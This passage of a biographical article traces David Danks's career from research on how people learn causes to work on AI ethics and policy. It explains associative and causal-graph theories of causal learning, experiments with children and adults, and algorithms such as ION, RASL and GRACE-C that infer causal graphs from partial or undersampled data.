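# David Danks: his career from causal cognition research to AI ethics and policy

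## Education, posts and honors, 1992 to 2026

David Danks is an American philosopher and cognitive scientist. He first studied how people learn what causes what, soon also built algorithms that infer causes from data, and now works largely on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Since January 2026 he has been at the University of Virginia (UVA), where he is the Polk Distinguished University Professor of Philosophy, Artificial Intelligence and Data Science. He belongs to both the philosophy department and the School of Data Science, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship to Study How AI Could Reshape Human Values* (2026). Several profiles, including *Dr. David Danks* on the site of CNAS, a Washington think tank, still list his previous post at the University of California, San Diego.

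Causal cognition is the way people learn, represent and reason about what causes what. Suppose someone sleeps badly after evenings when she drinks coffee. The coffee may be keeping her awake. Or she may drink it only when she has a deadline, and worry about the deadline may be keeping her awake, in which case giving up coffee will not help. A causal graph is a diagram of such a hypothesis, in which arrows from cause to effect join the variables (deadline, coffee, sleep) and have probabilities attached. Researchers also call it a causal graphical model or a causal Bayes net. The two hypotheses have different graphs and predict different data. If only the deadline affects her sleep, she should sleep equally badly on deadline evenings with and without coffee. If the graph also has an arrow from coffee to sleep, she should sleep worse on the deadline evenings when she drinks it. Causal discovery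 uses an algorithm to infer the graph from records of many such evenings.

Danks has used causal graphs in psychology, as a hypothesis about how people mentally represent causes and effects, and in computer science, where he has worked on algorithms that find such graphs.

### Training, 1992 to 2003

Danks studied philosophy at Princeton from 1992 to 1996 and graduated with an A.B. cum laude. He went straight on to UC San Diego, where he received an M.A. in December 1999 and a Ph.D. in philosophy in June 2001, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). The Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *David Danks* lists the same years for all three degrees. His dissertation was titled *The Epistemology of Causal Judgment*. Epistemology is the study of what justifies a belief, so the title already combined a question from philosophy with a subject from psychology.

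Danks spent 1998–99, perhaps the most consequential year of his training, away from San Diego as a visiting graduate student in a program in logic, computation and methodology at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Three philosophers there, Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, had written a well-known book on causation and causal graphs. Danks later said on the podcast *Complexity* that the line of research they belong to had influenced him deeply. Computer scientists, statisticians, working scientists and philosophers began that research together in the 1980s, and its best-known contributor is the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

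Danks presented his first research paper at an AI conference in Seattle in 2001, according to a 2018 interview in GeekWire. That year he and Glymour published a paper on the mathematics of Bayes nets whose variables take only two values, in the proceedings of a conference on uncertainty in AI. He was therefore working among AI researchers from the start, though he later asked them different kinds of questions.

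After his doctorate, he became a research scientist at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, a position he kept until 2012 alongside his later university job. In 2002–03 he also taught courses on the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of biology at Colorado College.

### Carnegie Mellon, 2003 to 2021

Danks returned to Carnegie Mellon in 2003 as an assistant professor of philosophy and became associate professor of philosophy and psychology in 2008. On July 1, 2014, he became a full professor and head of the Philosophy department, succeeding Scheines, who was leaving to become a dean. In 2016 he became the first L.L. Thurstone Professor of Philosophy and Psychology (Shilo Rea, *David Danks Named L.L. Thurstone Professor of Philosophy and Psychology*, 2016). Thurstone was an early member of the university's applied psychology division and a pioneer of psychometrics, the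 measurement of mental traits. The university reappointed Danks as head in October 2019, and he held the post until he left Carnegie Mellon in 2021.

The department was unusual. John Lehoczky, then the dean responsible for it, said in *Carnegie Mellon Appoints David Danks Head of its Philosophy Department* (2014) that no American program resembled it, because of its emphasis on "research that directly impacts the real world". He named computer science, mathematics, statistics, psychology, bioethics and human rights. This was promotional language, which the university reused almost word for word two years later, and the philosophers' research is better evidence that the department was unusual. Danks, Glymour and Spirtes were investigators in a National Institutes of Health (NIH) center that applied causal discovery to large biomedical data sets, and the NIH paid their theory group about $1.7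 million between 2014 and 2019. Danks and Scheines also had a National Science Foundation grant for case studies of causal discovery. A young philosopher who wanted to run experiments and write algorithms could make a career in such a department without leaving philosophy. Danks thought in 2014 that its potential was "under-recognized outside of the university". He also taught more traditional philosophy, including a course on Nietzsche that he gave seven times.

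His work for the wider university moved towards technology and society in the second half of his time there. In November 2016 the law firm K&L Gates gave Carnegie Mellon $10 million, most of it for research and teaching on the ethical and policy issues of AI, with new professorships, doctoral fellowships and a conference every two years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *K&L Gates, CMU Create $10 Million Endowment* (2016). The two new chairs went to the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh and the design scholar Molly Wright Steenson, as Carnegie Mellon University (2018) announced. Danks and Nourbakhsh directed the work under the endowment and chaired its first conference, in April 2018.

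In 2019, Danks became chief ethicist of the Block Center for Technology and Society, a new institute at the university that studies the economic, organizational and policy effects of new technologies. He also became a founding co-director of the Center for Informed Democracy and Social Cybersecurity (IDeaS), which studies how disinformation spreads online and how to counter it. The Knight Foundation gave IDeaS $5 million over six years. The $5 million is listed among Danks's grants, but it funded the whole center. According to Jason Maderer's *$5M Knight Foundation Investment Creates Center To Fight Online Disinformation* (2019), the computer scientist Kathleen Carley directed IDeaS, and Danks shared the position below her with Douglas Sicker, then head of engineering and public policy.

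### San Diego and Virginia

In 2021 Danks returned to UC San Diego, where he had earned his doctorate. According to *Danks, Harrell from Carnegie-Mellon to UC San Diego*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, his position was split evenly between the Philosophy department and the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute, and he also joined the university's Institute for Practical Ethics. His title was professor of data science, philosophy and policy, and no longer included "psychology", which had been in it since 2008. From 2023 he chaired the data science institute's faculty council.

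In July 2025 UVA announced his next appointment, the Polk professorship. The Jefferson Scholars Foundation, which supports scholars at UVA, funded the chair with $10 million, its largest commitment to any chair, according to its *Foundation-funded professorship brings leading AI ethics and philosophy scholar to UVA* (2025). Holders report directly to the university's leadership rather than to a single school. Danks started in January 2026, and Leiter Reports' *Danks from UC San Diego to Virginia* (2026) confirmed that he has tenure in both philosophy and data science. He brought his research group, the Data Intelligence Values Ethics Research Lab, and taught a course on data ethics in his first spring. He said he moved partly because of UVA's interest in the human side of technology. He also told The Cavalier Daily, the student newspaper, that he wanted to do policy work nearer to Washington.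 He had already served on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president. In October 2026 UVA announced that he had won an AI2050 Senior Fellowship for research on how AI changes human values.

### Dating the turn to ethics

Grants, job announcements and publication lists show what a scholar worked on, when, and who funded the work. They provide only weak evidence of motives and hardly any of influence. The documents on Danks are fairly informative about dates.

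Danks's early funding was all for research on causal cognition and causal discovery, or for closely related work on learning and data. The James S. McDonnell Foundation, a private funder of research on the mind, gave him a small grant in 2002. From 2005 he was one of twelve core members of a $2.25 million project on causal learning led by the psychologist Alison Gopnik. In 2008 the foundation made him a McDonnell Scholar, with $600,000 over six years. The foundation's summary of his project, *Integrating causal cognition, concepts and decision-making*, opens with a hungry person in an unfamiliar wilderness. She has to decide which objects might be food, watch what other animals eat to judge what is safe, choose something, and revise her beliefs after eating it. Psychologists had mostly studied these abilities one at a time. Participants in causal learning experiments rarely had to act, and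 participants in decision experiments were given the relevant probabilities. Danks proposed to use graphical models to build a single model of causal cognition, concepts and decision-making, and to study how a brain could implement it. The plan did not include ethics. His book *Unifying the Mind* (2014) came out of this work.

Danks published his first ethics paper in 2013, in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. He wrote it with J. H. Danks, on whether automated responses during cyberwarfare are morally permissible. In 2014 he published an essay on mass electronic surveillance, and in 2016 a chapter on the people involved in cyber operations.

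Danks's list of 75 journal articles and book chapters, in rough order of date up to August 2024, shows how quickly the balance of his work shifted toward the ethics and governance of technology. Judging by their titles, none of the first 25 (2003 to 2012) deals with these subjects, but five of the next 25 (2013 to 2019) and 14 of the last 25 (2021 onwards) do. Any reasonable way of sorting the papers would show this trend, though the sorting takes some judgment. A recent paper on making online platforms "epistemically healthier", for instance, counts here as theory of knowledge.

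These dates lag behind the work, since a paper published in 2013 was presumably under way by 2012. Danks had also dealt with ethical questions at work well before he published on any. He joined Carnegie Mellon's Institutional Review Board, which decides whether research on human subjects may go ahead, in 2004, and chaired it from 2009 to 2014. In August 2010 he lectured to cognitive scientists at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, as Elizabeth Long reported in *Researcher wants to get to the heart of causal learning and causal reasoning* (2010). He suggested practical uses for his research there, such as getting people under stress to let go of a hypothesis that the evidence no longer supports. This background makes a first ethics paper about warfare seem less abrupt, though neither the board work nor the lecture proves where the idea came from.

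The university was slow to describe Danks as an ethicist. When it named him department head in April 2014, its summary of his research didn't mention ethics, although his cyberwarfare paper had come out a year earlier. In September 2016, Rea called cyberwarfare ethics "an additional focus". In April 2017, she called him a leading expert in the ethics of AI in *David Danks Wins 2017 Andrew Carnegie Fellowship*.

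That fellowship was his first outside grant for ethical work. The Carnegie Corporation of New York gave $200,000 to each of 35 scholars, and Danks proposed to study how autonomous technologies affect trust between people and between people and machines. He chose four cases: self-driving vehicles, autonomous weapons (physical and cyber), medical decision systems and robots, and mass surveillance. He planned to develop general principles for identifying threats to trust and then apply them. In the same year he published his first papers on algorithmic bias and on regulating autonomous systems. If a single year must mark his turn to ethics, 2017 is a better choice than 2013, because from then on he had dedicated funding for the subject and published on it steadily. His teaching shifted a little later, when he first offered "AI, Society, and Humanity" in the fall of 2018. Five of the six courses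 he lists at UC San Diego have "ethics" in the title.

It is harder to establish why Danks turned to AI ethics. Scheines, who had known his work for years, told Rea in 2017 that Danks became interested in surveillance and cyberwarfare, and that this work led him to the subject of trust. In the Jefferson Scholars Foundation's 2025 announcement, Danks said that he had always wanted to understand the human mind, and that this curiosity grew into a question about "the principles of any mind, whether human or machine". This was a retrospective remark for a celebratory occasion, and it explains his interest in AI better than his interest in ethics. He came closer to explaining his interest in ethics in 2026, when he told The Cavalier Daily that he wanted to teach students "how not to make the mistakes that my generation has made" in building AI systems.

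Danks continued his earlier causal research. In 2017, the year of the Carnegie Fellowship, he also began a causal modeling project for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Carnegie Mellon's share of the funding was about $549,000, more than twice the size of the fellowship. DARPA later also funded his ethical work on whether AI should help decide whom to treat first when casualties outnumber medics. At San Diego, he ran that project alongside one for the National Institute of Mental Health. As he explained in UC San Diego's *AI Creeps Closer to Human Agency*, he and his colleagues on the second project used brain scans to find out how brain regions influence one another in people with schizophrenia. The papers that the UVA School of Data Science lists as forthcoming include one on moral responsibility for AI systems with many uses and another on combining fast and slow brain scans.

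## Theory and experiments on how people learn causes

Psychologists have two main explanations of how people learn causes from experience, such as whether coffee makes them sleep badly. On the associative account, coffee and bad sleep become linked in a person's mind, and each new evening strengthens or weakens the link. On the other account, she is trying, probably without knowing it, to find the right causal graph. Danks's first journal article and several later papers are about how much these accounts differ and which observations could distinguish between them.

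### The Rescorla-Wagner rule and its equilibria

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the most influential associative rule in 1972. It began as a theory of animal conditioning, and psychologists later applied it to human judgments about causes. The learner keeps a number, V, for the strength of each cue. On every trial she adds up the strengths of the cues that are present, and the sum is her prediction. Then she sees what happens and corrects those strengths in proportion to her error. In the notation of Navarro, in *RW1972*, slightly simplified, the change in the strength of cue i is

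ΔVᵢ = αᵢ β (λ − ΣV)

Here αᵢ depends on the cue and β on the outcome, and together they set the speed of learning. λ is 1 if the effect occurs and 0 if it does not, and ΣV is the prediction. The strength of an absent cue does not change.

Suppose the coffee drinker keeps a record of 40 evenings. She slept badly after 15 of the 20 evenings with coffee and 5 of the 20 without. The two cues are coffee and a constant background, which is everything present every evening, such as the mattress and the street noise. Both cues start with a strength of zero, and α times β is 0.1. After the first coffee evening that ends badly, the error is 1 and both strengths rise to 0.1. If the next evening goes the same way, her prediction is 0.2, the error is 0.8, and both strengths rise to 0.18. A good night after coffee would lower both.

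The strengths keep changing because she never predicts a night perfectly, but they approach values at which the upward and downward corrections cancel, making the expected change in every strength zero. These values are the equilibrium of the rule. If she learns equally fast from bad nights and good ones, the two strengths must add up to 0.75, the probability of the effect on coffee evenings, because the strength of coffee changes only on those evenings. The background must also balance on evenings without coffee, when the probability is 0.25. The equilibrium strengths are therefore 0.25 for the background and 0.50 for coffee. At these values, the 15 bad nights after coffee each produce an error of 0.25 and the 5 good ones each produce an error of −0.75, so the errors sum to zero.

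This result depends on the learning rates being equal. If she corrected herself twice as strongly after bad nights as after good ones, the background would settle at 0.40 and coffee at about 0.46.

When the rates are equal, the equilibrium for coffee is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.75 − 0.25, which psychologists call ΔP. According to one theory, people's causal judgments track ΔP. When there are several possible causes, the theory uses a conditional version, which compares evenings with and without coffee, first when there is a deadline and then when there is none. The theory predicts that people's judgment will match the two differences if they are equal, and makes no prediction if they are not.

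Earlier work had established the equilibria of the Rescorla-Wagner rule in many cases, and Danks's *Equilibria of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (2003) characterized them in full generality. *Dynamical Causal Learning* (2002), a conference paper by Danks, Griffiths and Tenenbaum, gives the most important consequence for psychology, which is that the rule converges to the conditional ΔP in exactly those situations where the ΔP theory makes a prediction. In those situations, a person who adjusts associations up and down will eventually give the same answer as a person who compares probabilities. An experimenter who records only final judgments after many trials therefore cannot tell which kind of learner she is studying.

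### Causal power and the course of learning

Both of these people might be estimating the wrong quantity. Cheng (1997) argued in *From Covariation to Causation* that people use the difference in probabilities as evidence about a cause's unobservable power to produce its effect. Of the 20 coffee evenings, about 5 would have ended badly anyway. Coffee could have spoiled the other 15, and it seems to have spoiled 10 of them. Its causal power is therefore 10/15, or 0.67. In probabilities, this is 0.50/(1 − 0.25).

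This step assumes that coffee and the other causes act independently, and that the other causes are equally common on evenings with and without coffee. If she drinks coffee mainly before deadlines, the second assumption fails, and neither 0.50 nor 0.67 measures coffee's effect.

Cheng illustrates her theory with a medical test she once took. A doctor scratched her back in many places and put a different food on each scratch. Hives broke out at every spot because she was allergic to the scratches. Hives were just as likely without the food, so ΔP was zero for every food, and a Rescorla-Wagner learner would eventually conclude that all of them were harmless. The doctor rightly did not. In Cheng's formula, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the causal power is undefined. In experiments with the same structure, people expressed uncertainty when they had the option. But according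 to Danks and colleagues, numerous studies had tested both her theory and the ΔP theory by 2002, and some results confirmed each theory while others disconfirmed it.

These mostly tested people's final judgments. Danks, Griffiths and Tenenbaum studied how judgments change along the way, using data the psychologist David Shanks published in 1995. Shanks showed people a series of tanks, some with camouflage and some without, and told them which ones the enemy had destroyed. After every five tanks, people rated the effect of camouflage from −100 (always prevents destruction) to +100 (always produces it). In one condition the probability of destruction was 0.75 with camouflage and 0.25 without, the same figures as in the coffee example. The average rating rose slowly towards its final level. In another condition the probability was 0.75 either way. People at first rated camouflage as partly causing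 the destruction, and only later rated its effect near zero.

To compare the rival theories, the three researchers treated each one as a way of learning the same small causal graph, in which a constant background and one candidate cause may each have an arrow to the effect. The theories differ in how the causes combine and in what the learner is unsure about. Recalculating ΔP or causal power after each tank gave the wrong curves, because the estimates reached their final values almost at once. A modified Rescorla-Wagner rule, which also adjusts the strengths of absent cues, gave the right shape. The researchers' own new rule, which corrects errors in a similar way but combines causes as Cheng proposed, did too. With one candidate cause, and under simplifying assumptions, the new rule settles at the causal power, and they conjectured that it would also do so with several candidate causes.

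Their Bayesian model also fit. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it by the laws of probability as evidence comes in. Here the hypotheses were that camouflage promotes destruction, prevents it, or does nothing. The learner's rating is the average of the causal strengths under the three hypotheses, weighted by the probability of each. The rating rises slowly because the learner does not know at first whether camouflage has any effect. The model reproduced the early mistake about useless camouflage only when the researchers assumed that people expect effects to be rare without an observed cause.

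Three quite different models reproduced the main features of one data set, with parameters that the researchers chose. The researchers did not conclude that any one model was best. The modified rule was easy to compute but had little rational justification, while the computation the Bayesian model required grew exponentially with the number of causes. Another reason for caution is that Shanks's curves were averages over people, and an average can rise smoothly even if each person changes her mind abruptly, at a different moment.

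Yuille (2004), in *The Rescorla-Wagner Algorithm and Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Causal Parameters*, further narrowed the division between association and causal graphs by proving that, under certain conditions, a single generalized version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule can learn the parameters of both the ΔP model and Cheng's. Learners can therefore estimate the strength of a causal link by correcting errors one at a time, though it is less clear that they could learn the link's direction this way.

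### Blickets and puppets

Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues (2004) took up that problem in *A theory of causal learning in children*. They proposed that young children build "causal maps", representations of what causes what that do not depend on the child's own position or actions, and that causal graphs describe these maps well. Danks was the last of the six authors. Several of the experiments came from earlier papers by his co-authors, and his own research bears most directly on the paper's treatment of the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

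The first apparatus was the blicket detector, a box controlled by a hidden assistant that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on it. An experimenter told three- and four-year-olds that blickets make the machine go. In one task, block A set it off alone, block B did not, and the two together set it off twice. In the comparison task, A set it off alone three times, while B alone failed once and then worked twice. So A succeeded three times out of three in both tasks, and B two out of three. If children only counted successes, they should have treated B the same way in both tasks. Instead, they called B a blicket 41% of the time in the first task and 81.5% in the second, and they nearly always called A a blicket. Thirty-month-olds, who had to pick a single block, chose A 78% of the time in the first task and showed no preference in the second.

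The children seem to have noticed that B made no difference once A was on the machine. But Gopnik and colleagues acknowledged that a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a high learning rate would also favor A, so they needed a harder case. In the next experiment, A and B together set off the machine twice, and then A went on alone. Three- and four-year-olds always said that B was a blicket if A failed, but only 31% of the time if A worked. B was not on the machine in that trial, so the original Rescorla-Wagner rule leaves B's strength unchanged whatever A does. The result was still not decisive, because the version of the rule that adjusts absent cues can explain it.

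The strongest evidence against association came from an experiment with puppets, which were colored balls on sticks behind a small stage. Four-year-olds learned that a "special" puppet makes another one move. They then saw two puppets, X and Y, move together several times. The experimenter reached over the stage and visibly pulled Y, and X stayed still. If Y made X move, pulling Y should have moved X. The children picked X as the special puppet 78% of the time. In a control condition, the experimenter put a rock in front of Y instead of pulling it, and the children picked X 31% of the time, no better than chance. An associative rule works only if the possible cause and effect are identified in advance, and the children couldn't identify them from the timing of the movements.

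Association could still explain these answers if the children had ruled out Y simply because it had once failed to move X. The researchers therefore told a new group that special puppets "almost always" make others move, and asked about each puppet separately. X and Y moved together five times, and Y moved alone once, when the experimenter pulled it. Another group saw puppets U and V move together five times and U move alone once, but the experimenter visibly pulled U every time. Y was therefore associated with X exactly as U was with V, yet 10 of 16 children consistently denied that Y was special, while only 1 of 16 consistently denied that U was.

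This is a good argument because only the interventions differed, and the children's answers differed with them. However, each group had only 16 children, and a hand on U in every trial may also have drawn their attention to U. The researchers proposed a further control in which the experimenter would point at a moving puppet instead of pulling it. Adults had responded to this control as predicted, but the work with children was still under way. The researchers also said that the experiments could not identify how children learn, and that they did not believe children have "little graphs in their heads". Their claim was about which conclusions children draw from which evidence.

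### Expectations about how reliable causes are

The children reached their conclusions after four to six trials, which is very little data by statistical standards. To get the same conclusions from one standard algorithm for learning graphs, Gopnik and colleagues had to count each trial as many, perhaps a hundred. People might reasonably trust so few cases if they expect a cause to work every time, because a single success or failure would then be enough to tell whether something is a cause.

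Danks and Phuong Dinh, of Carnegie Mellon's psychology department, tested how expectations about how reliably causes work affect adults' learning. In the main experiment of *Expectations of Causal Determinism in Causal Learning* (Dinh and Danks, 2022), 81 people watched short animations of a ball that begins to move. In the "launch" series, another ball hits it first. In the "blink" series, it flickers between two colors before moving. An earlier experiment had shown that people expect a collision to set the ball moving far more reliably than a flicker. Each series had 12 events, and for each person one of the two series included three failures, the first at the fifth event.

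Between the first event and the first failure, ratings of the collision as a cause fell by 58 points on a scale from −100 to +100. Ratings of the flicker fell by about 40 points less. Dinh and Danks concluded that a failure weakens belief in a cause more when people expect the cause to be deterministic, and that models of gradual learning do not easily explain this. The second conclusion seems a little strong, because under any error-driven rule a failure has a larger effect when the prediction was higher, which would explain some of the extra fall. The simple Rescorla-Wagner rule has more difficulty explaining why people rated the collision 62 points above the flicker after a single event. A learner who starts both causes at zero and learns about them equally fast has no reason to rate them differently at that point.

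In *Expectations of Determinism Underlie Domain Effects on Adult Causal Learning*, Dinh and Danks (2023) gave 240 adults brief stories from physics, biology or psychology and asked in how many cases out of 100 the effect would follow the cause. Participants then saw 12 cases and revised their estimates after each one. Higher initial estimates went with higher later ones, by about 0.4 points for each initial point when the cause always worked and 0.55 when it worked in 9 of the 12 cases. A second study, with 195 adults, suggested that beliefs about a whole field such as physics affect judgments mostly through what people expect of the particular cause they are judging.

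The researchers measured these expectations rather than manipulating them, so a common cause could explain the link with learning. For example, people who give high numbers on one question may also do so on the next. In a more direct test in 2022, the researchers told 327 people that some alien objects behaved either consistently or inconsistently, then showed them the same kinds of animation. The instructions had no consistent effect on ratings, and any effect had largely disappeared by the twelfth event. The researchers suggested that the instructions may have been too brief, or that the mention of aliens may have made everyone expect surprises. So far, there is stronger evidence that expectations shape learning than there is about which expectations matter.

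### *Unifying the Mind* and the problem of confirmation

In *Unifying the Mind*, the book from his McDonnell project, Danks goes well beyond these experiments and argues that causal reasoning, concepts and decisions all draw on one shared store of graphical models. A graph can represent how wings, flight and nesting in trees depend on one another, and so serve as part of someone's concept of a bird. A graph can also represent how coffee affects sleep, and a person can use that same graph to decide whether to order a cup. On this view, the three abilities use the same information in different ways.

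An obvious objection is that graphical models are extremely flexible. If almost any pattern of judgment fits some graph, drawing a graph for each of three abilities does not show that the abilities share anything in the mind. The best reply is that a shared store, unlike separate stores, should make whatever a person learns in one task, including mistakes, immediately available for the others.

The blicket experiments offer a small test of the thesis. After seeing A and B make the machine go together, children had to say whether B was a blicket and then make the machine go themselves. When A had failed alone, they called B a blicket every time and put B on the machine by itself 84% of the time. When A had worked alone, they did so 31% and 19% of the time. The children's decisions therefore followed the same pattern as their classifications, although they had never seen B on the machine alone.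 This is what we would expect if the thesis were true, but it isn't strong support, because two separate systems that learned from the same trials could agree just as well. Better evidence would come from a case where the task changes what people learn and the resulting error then appears in a different task.

In *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences* (2011), Danks and the philosopher Frederick Eberhardt had already criticized Bayesian modelers of the mind for accepting similarly weak evidence. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% probable that a block is a blicket. Everyone who has that evidence and wants to be right as often as possible should say "blicket". In experiments, though, only about 70% of a group may say it, and modelers have counted this match with the probability as confirmation that people are Bayesian. Eberhardt and Danks objected that the match confirms the model only with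 extra, untested assumptions about how people turn beliefs into answers. A modeler can instead adopt a weaker standard of rationality that permits such answers, but then the Bayesian model is no longer the only one that meets it.

The objection applies to the interpretation of the 31% for block B. About half the blocks in the children's warm-up were blickets, and on a Bayesian analysis the chance that B is a blicket returns to about half once A has worked alone. The percentage alone could mean that most children were moderately doubtful, or that a third were sure B was a blicket and the rest were sure it wasn't. Either way, what happened to A changed their answers about B, which is enough to count against the original Rescorla-Wagner rule.

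Experiments like these can show that people are able to reason in a certain way. If thirty-month-olds can tell a block that works from one that merely accompanies it, then any theory that implies they can't is wrong, however artificial the box. The experiments don't establish how often people reason this way at home, and formal models help less with that question than one might hope. Cheng's theory starts from candidate causes that someone has already picked out, and she said that it does not explain how people select them. Shanks named the camouflage, and the experimenter with the detector told children that blickets make it go. No one suggests deadlines to the coffee drinker, so she has to think of them herself before she can compare evenings with and without one.

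One of the puppet experiments was closer to her situation. Sixteen four-year-olds saw two puppets move together, and then saw the experimenter pull each one without moving the other, so neither puppet could be the cause. When the experimenter asked why the puppets had moved together, nine of the children named something they could not see, such as "you behind there". Gopnik and colleagues called the study preliminary, and an adult behind a stage is easier to identify as a cause than next week's deadline.

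## Algorithms that infer causes from data, and how they were tested

A causal discovery algorithm can find causes only among the variables in its data, just as the coffee drinker can find them only among the things she records. Danks has also worked on cases where no single dataset contains all the variables, and on undersampling, where measurements are taken more slowly than the causes act.

### Datasets that share only some variables

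Suppose one study records deadlines and coffee, and another records coffee and sleep. The correlation between deadlines and sleep can't be computed, because nobody has recorded them together. Danks wrote about this problem in a 2002 conference paper, and in 2005 he gave a rule that can sometimes show that two variables have no causal connection even though nobody has measured them together. *Integrating locally learned causal structures with overlapping variables* (Tillman, Danks and Glymour, 2008) presented a general algorithm called ION.

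Combining the studies can rule out some causes. Suppose coffee is correlated with deadlines in the first study but not with sleep in the second. Then deadlines do not cause bad sleep. If they did, whatever connects coffee with deadlines would also connect it with sleep, and the second study would have found a correlation. This argument assumes that effects never cancel exactly, which researchers call faithfulness. If coffee improved sleep just enough to offset the deadlines, the second study would find no correlation, and the conclusion would be wrong.

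ION takes one graph per dataset, which a standard algorithm has already inferred. These graphs can leave the direction of an arrow open and can show that two variables share an unrecorded cause. ION first connects every pair of variables, with all directions open. It then deletes the connections that the input graphs rule out and copies the directions that they settle. Some pairs of variables are unrelated in at least one dataset, either outright or among cases that match on other variables. For each such pair, ION lists the routes in the new graph that might still connect them. It finds every minimal set of changes that would block all these routes and applies each set to a separate copy of the graph. It discards the copies that contradict an input graph. Finally, it tries deleting further connections and keeps every result that still fits the input graphs.

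ION often returns several graphs because there may be several ways to block the routes. In the example, deadlines and sleep may have no connection, or a sick child may put her behind with her work and keep her awake, as long as the deadlines are not what makes her drink coffee. Neither study shows which of these graphs is correct. Tillman and colleagues proved that, if the input graphs are correct, ION returns every graph consistent with all of them, and no others.

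They first tested ION on simulated data, where researchers know the true graph because they generated the data from it. They drew 100 random graphs with four variables, and from each one generated two datasets that each covered two or three of the variables. ION made slightly more errors than standard algorithms that received all four variables together. It rarely added a false connection, and it missed fewer true ones as the samples grew from 50 cases to 2,500. An existing method that fills in the missing values connected nearly every pair of variables, and some of its runs took several hours.

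The researchers also split a real dataset on IQ, brain measurements and other traits into two overlapping parts. ION recovered from the parts exactly the graph that a standard algorithm found in the whole dataset. Splitting the data had therefore lost nothing, but nobody knew whether that graph was correct. ION was practical only for small problems. With more variables, the search soon becomes too large, and statistical errors can make the input graphs contradict one another, so ION may return no graph at all. Tillman and Spirtes (2011) later worked on the problem of contradictory inputs.

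### What slow measurement hides

Danks began publishing on undersampling with the computer scientist Sergey Plis, his main collaborator on the subject. Their paper *Learning Causal Structure from Undersampled Time Series* (2013) gave a formal account of the problem.

Suppose X affects Y one step later, Y affects Z one step later, and nothing else has an effect. A change in X at step 1 alters Y at step 2 and Z at step 3. Someone who measures only at odd-numbered steps will find that X predicts the next measurement of Z. She will find no connection between Y and either of the others, because Y at step 1 affects only Z at step 2, which she doesn't measure. Her graph will have a single arrow, from X to Z. If she wants to control Z, she will ignore Y, although holding Y fixed would stop X from affecting Z.

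*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) gives two rules that cover the general case. If we measure every u steps, the measured graph has an arrow from one variable to another exactly when the true graph has a path of u arrows from the first to the second. The measured graph has a double-headed arrow between two variables when some variable reaches both by paths of equal length, shorter than u, because that variable's value at an unmeasured step is then a hidden common cause.

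The difficulty is working backwards from the measurements to the causal graph. If we know that the measurements came every second step, X → Y → Z is the only graph of these three variables that fits. Without knowing the rate, we can't rule out a graph with only a single arrow from X to Z, so there are two candidates.

Even a known rate may not be enough to identify the causes. Suppose that A and B affect only each other. After two steps, each one's influence has returned to itself, so measurements at every second step look the same as if each affected only itself. Danks and Plis showed that such ambiguity arises in general, even with unlimited data and a small, known rate.

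Adding slower measurements can help. If we also measure A and B every third step, their mutual influence appears as arrows between them, while two variables that affect only themselves still look unconnected. Solovyeva, Danks and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Learning through Deliberate Undersampling*, gave an algorithm that combines measurements at two rates. In one example, 11 graphs fitted the measurements at every fourth step, and only three of them also fitted those at every fifth. When a second, slower rate helped in simulations with five to nine variables, it usually cut the number of candidate graphs by a factor of up to a few hundred. They had no test for predicting whether it would help.

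### Searching for every graph that fits

*Rate-Agnostic (Causal) Structure Learning* (Plis, Danks and colleagues, 2015) presented three algorithms, known as RASL, that find all the graphs that could have produced a measured graph at some sampling rate. RASL builds candidate graphs one arrow at a time and works out how each would look at slower and slower rates, stopping when a version repeats, because even slower rates would add nothing new. If every version of a candidate contains an arrow that the measured graph lacks, RASL drops that candidate and every larger graph that contains it, because adding arrows cannot remove the extra ones.

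The simulations used graphs of only five or six variables. In their published reviews of *Rate-Agnostic (Causal) Structure Learning*, referees for the AI conference NeurIPS objected to the small graphs and the lack of real data, and one warned that the sets of answers might be too large to use. Another complained that the paper neglected how to learn the measured graph. Plis and his co-authors replied that one version could handle ten or more variables, though too slowly for thousands of tests. They saw RASL's ability to accept a measured graph from any source as a strength, because scientists can use whichever method suits their field. This approach is reasonable, but it leaves a hard part of the problem unsolved. Cook, Danks and Plis addressed that part in *Learning Dynamic Structure from Undersampled Data* (2017) and showed that undersampling makes even the measured graph difficult to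 learn.

Hyttinen, Danks, Eberhardt and colleagues replaced the special-purpose search with answer set programming, in which the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and a general-purpose solver finds the solutions. The program lists which arrows the measured graph has and which it lacks. It treats any true graph, paired with any rate in a given range, as a candidate. It then uses the two rules above to derive the measured graph each candidate would produce, and rejects those that don't match the actual one. With sparse graphs and measurements at every second step, the solver handled 65 variables within an hour, while an earlier search algorithm reached 35.

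In that test, the solver received an error-free measured graph. A graph estimated from data usually contains errors, so there may be no true graph that fits it. Hyttinen and colleagues therefore also weighted each arrow and each missing arrow by its reliability, and had the solver find the graph with the smallest total penalty for mismatches. Starting from simulated data with 1,000 time points, this version took considerable time and found the best solution for graphs of up to 12 variables, compared with 65 when the measured graph was error-free.

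The next advance, *GRACE-C* (Abavisani, Danks and Plis, 2022), used the fact that many systems consist of modules, groups of variables in which each one affects all the others, directly or indirectly. Under a weak condition, which holds if at least one variable in each module affects itself, undersampling does not change which variables belong to which module. The solver can therefore reject any candidate graph with an arrow between modules that the measured graph does not connect.

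On one graph with six variables, the new method took six seconds, while RASL took nearly 1,000 minutes. The new method took about 20 minutes on a graph of 98 variables, divided into 14 modules of seven. Large modules remained a serious obstacle. When 32 variables formed a single module and measurements were taken at every fourth step, the solver finished none of the graphs within 24 hours.

These runs also began with correct measured graphs. To test the effect of errors, Abavisani and colleagues deleted one arrow from each measured graph. The solver still often recovered the true graph, except when the measurements were very slow. The results improved when the solver returned a set of graphs and the researchers scored only the best one. This scoring is generous, because a scientist who doesn't know the true graph can't be sure of choosing the best. Noisy data can also produce worse errors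 than a single deleted arrow.

### Brain scans

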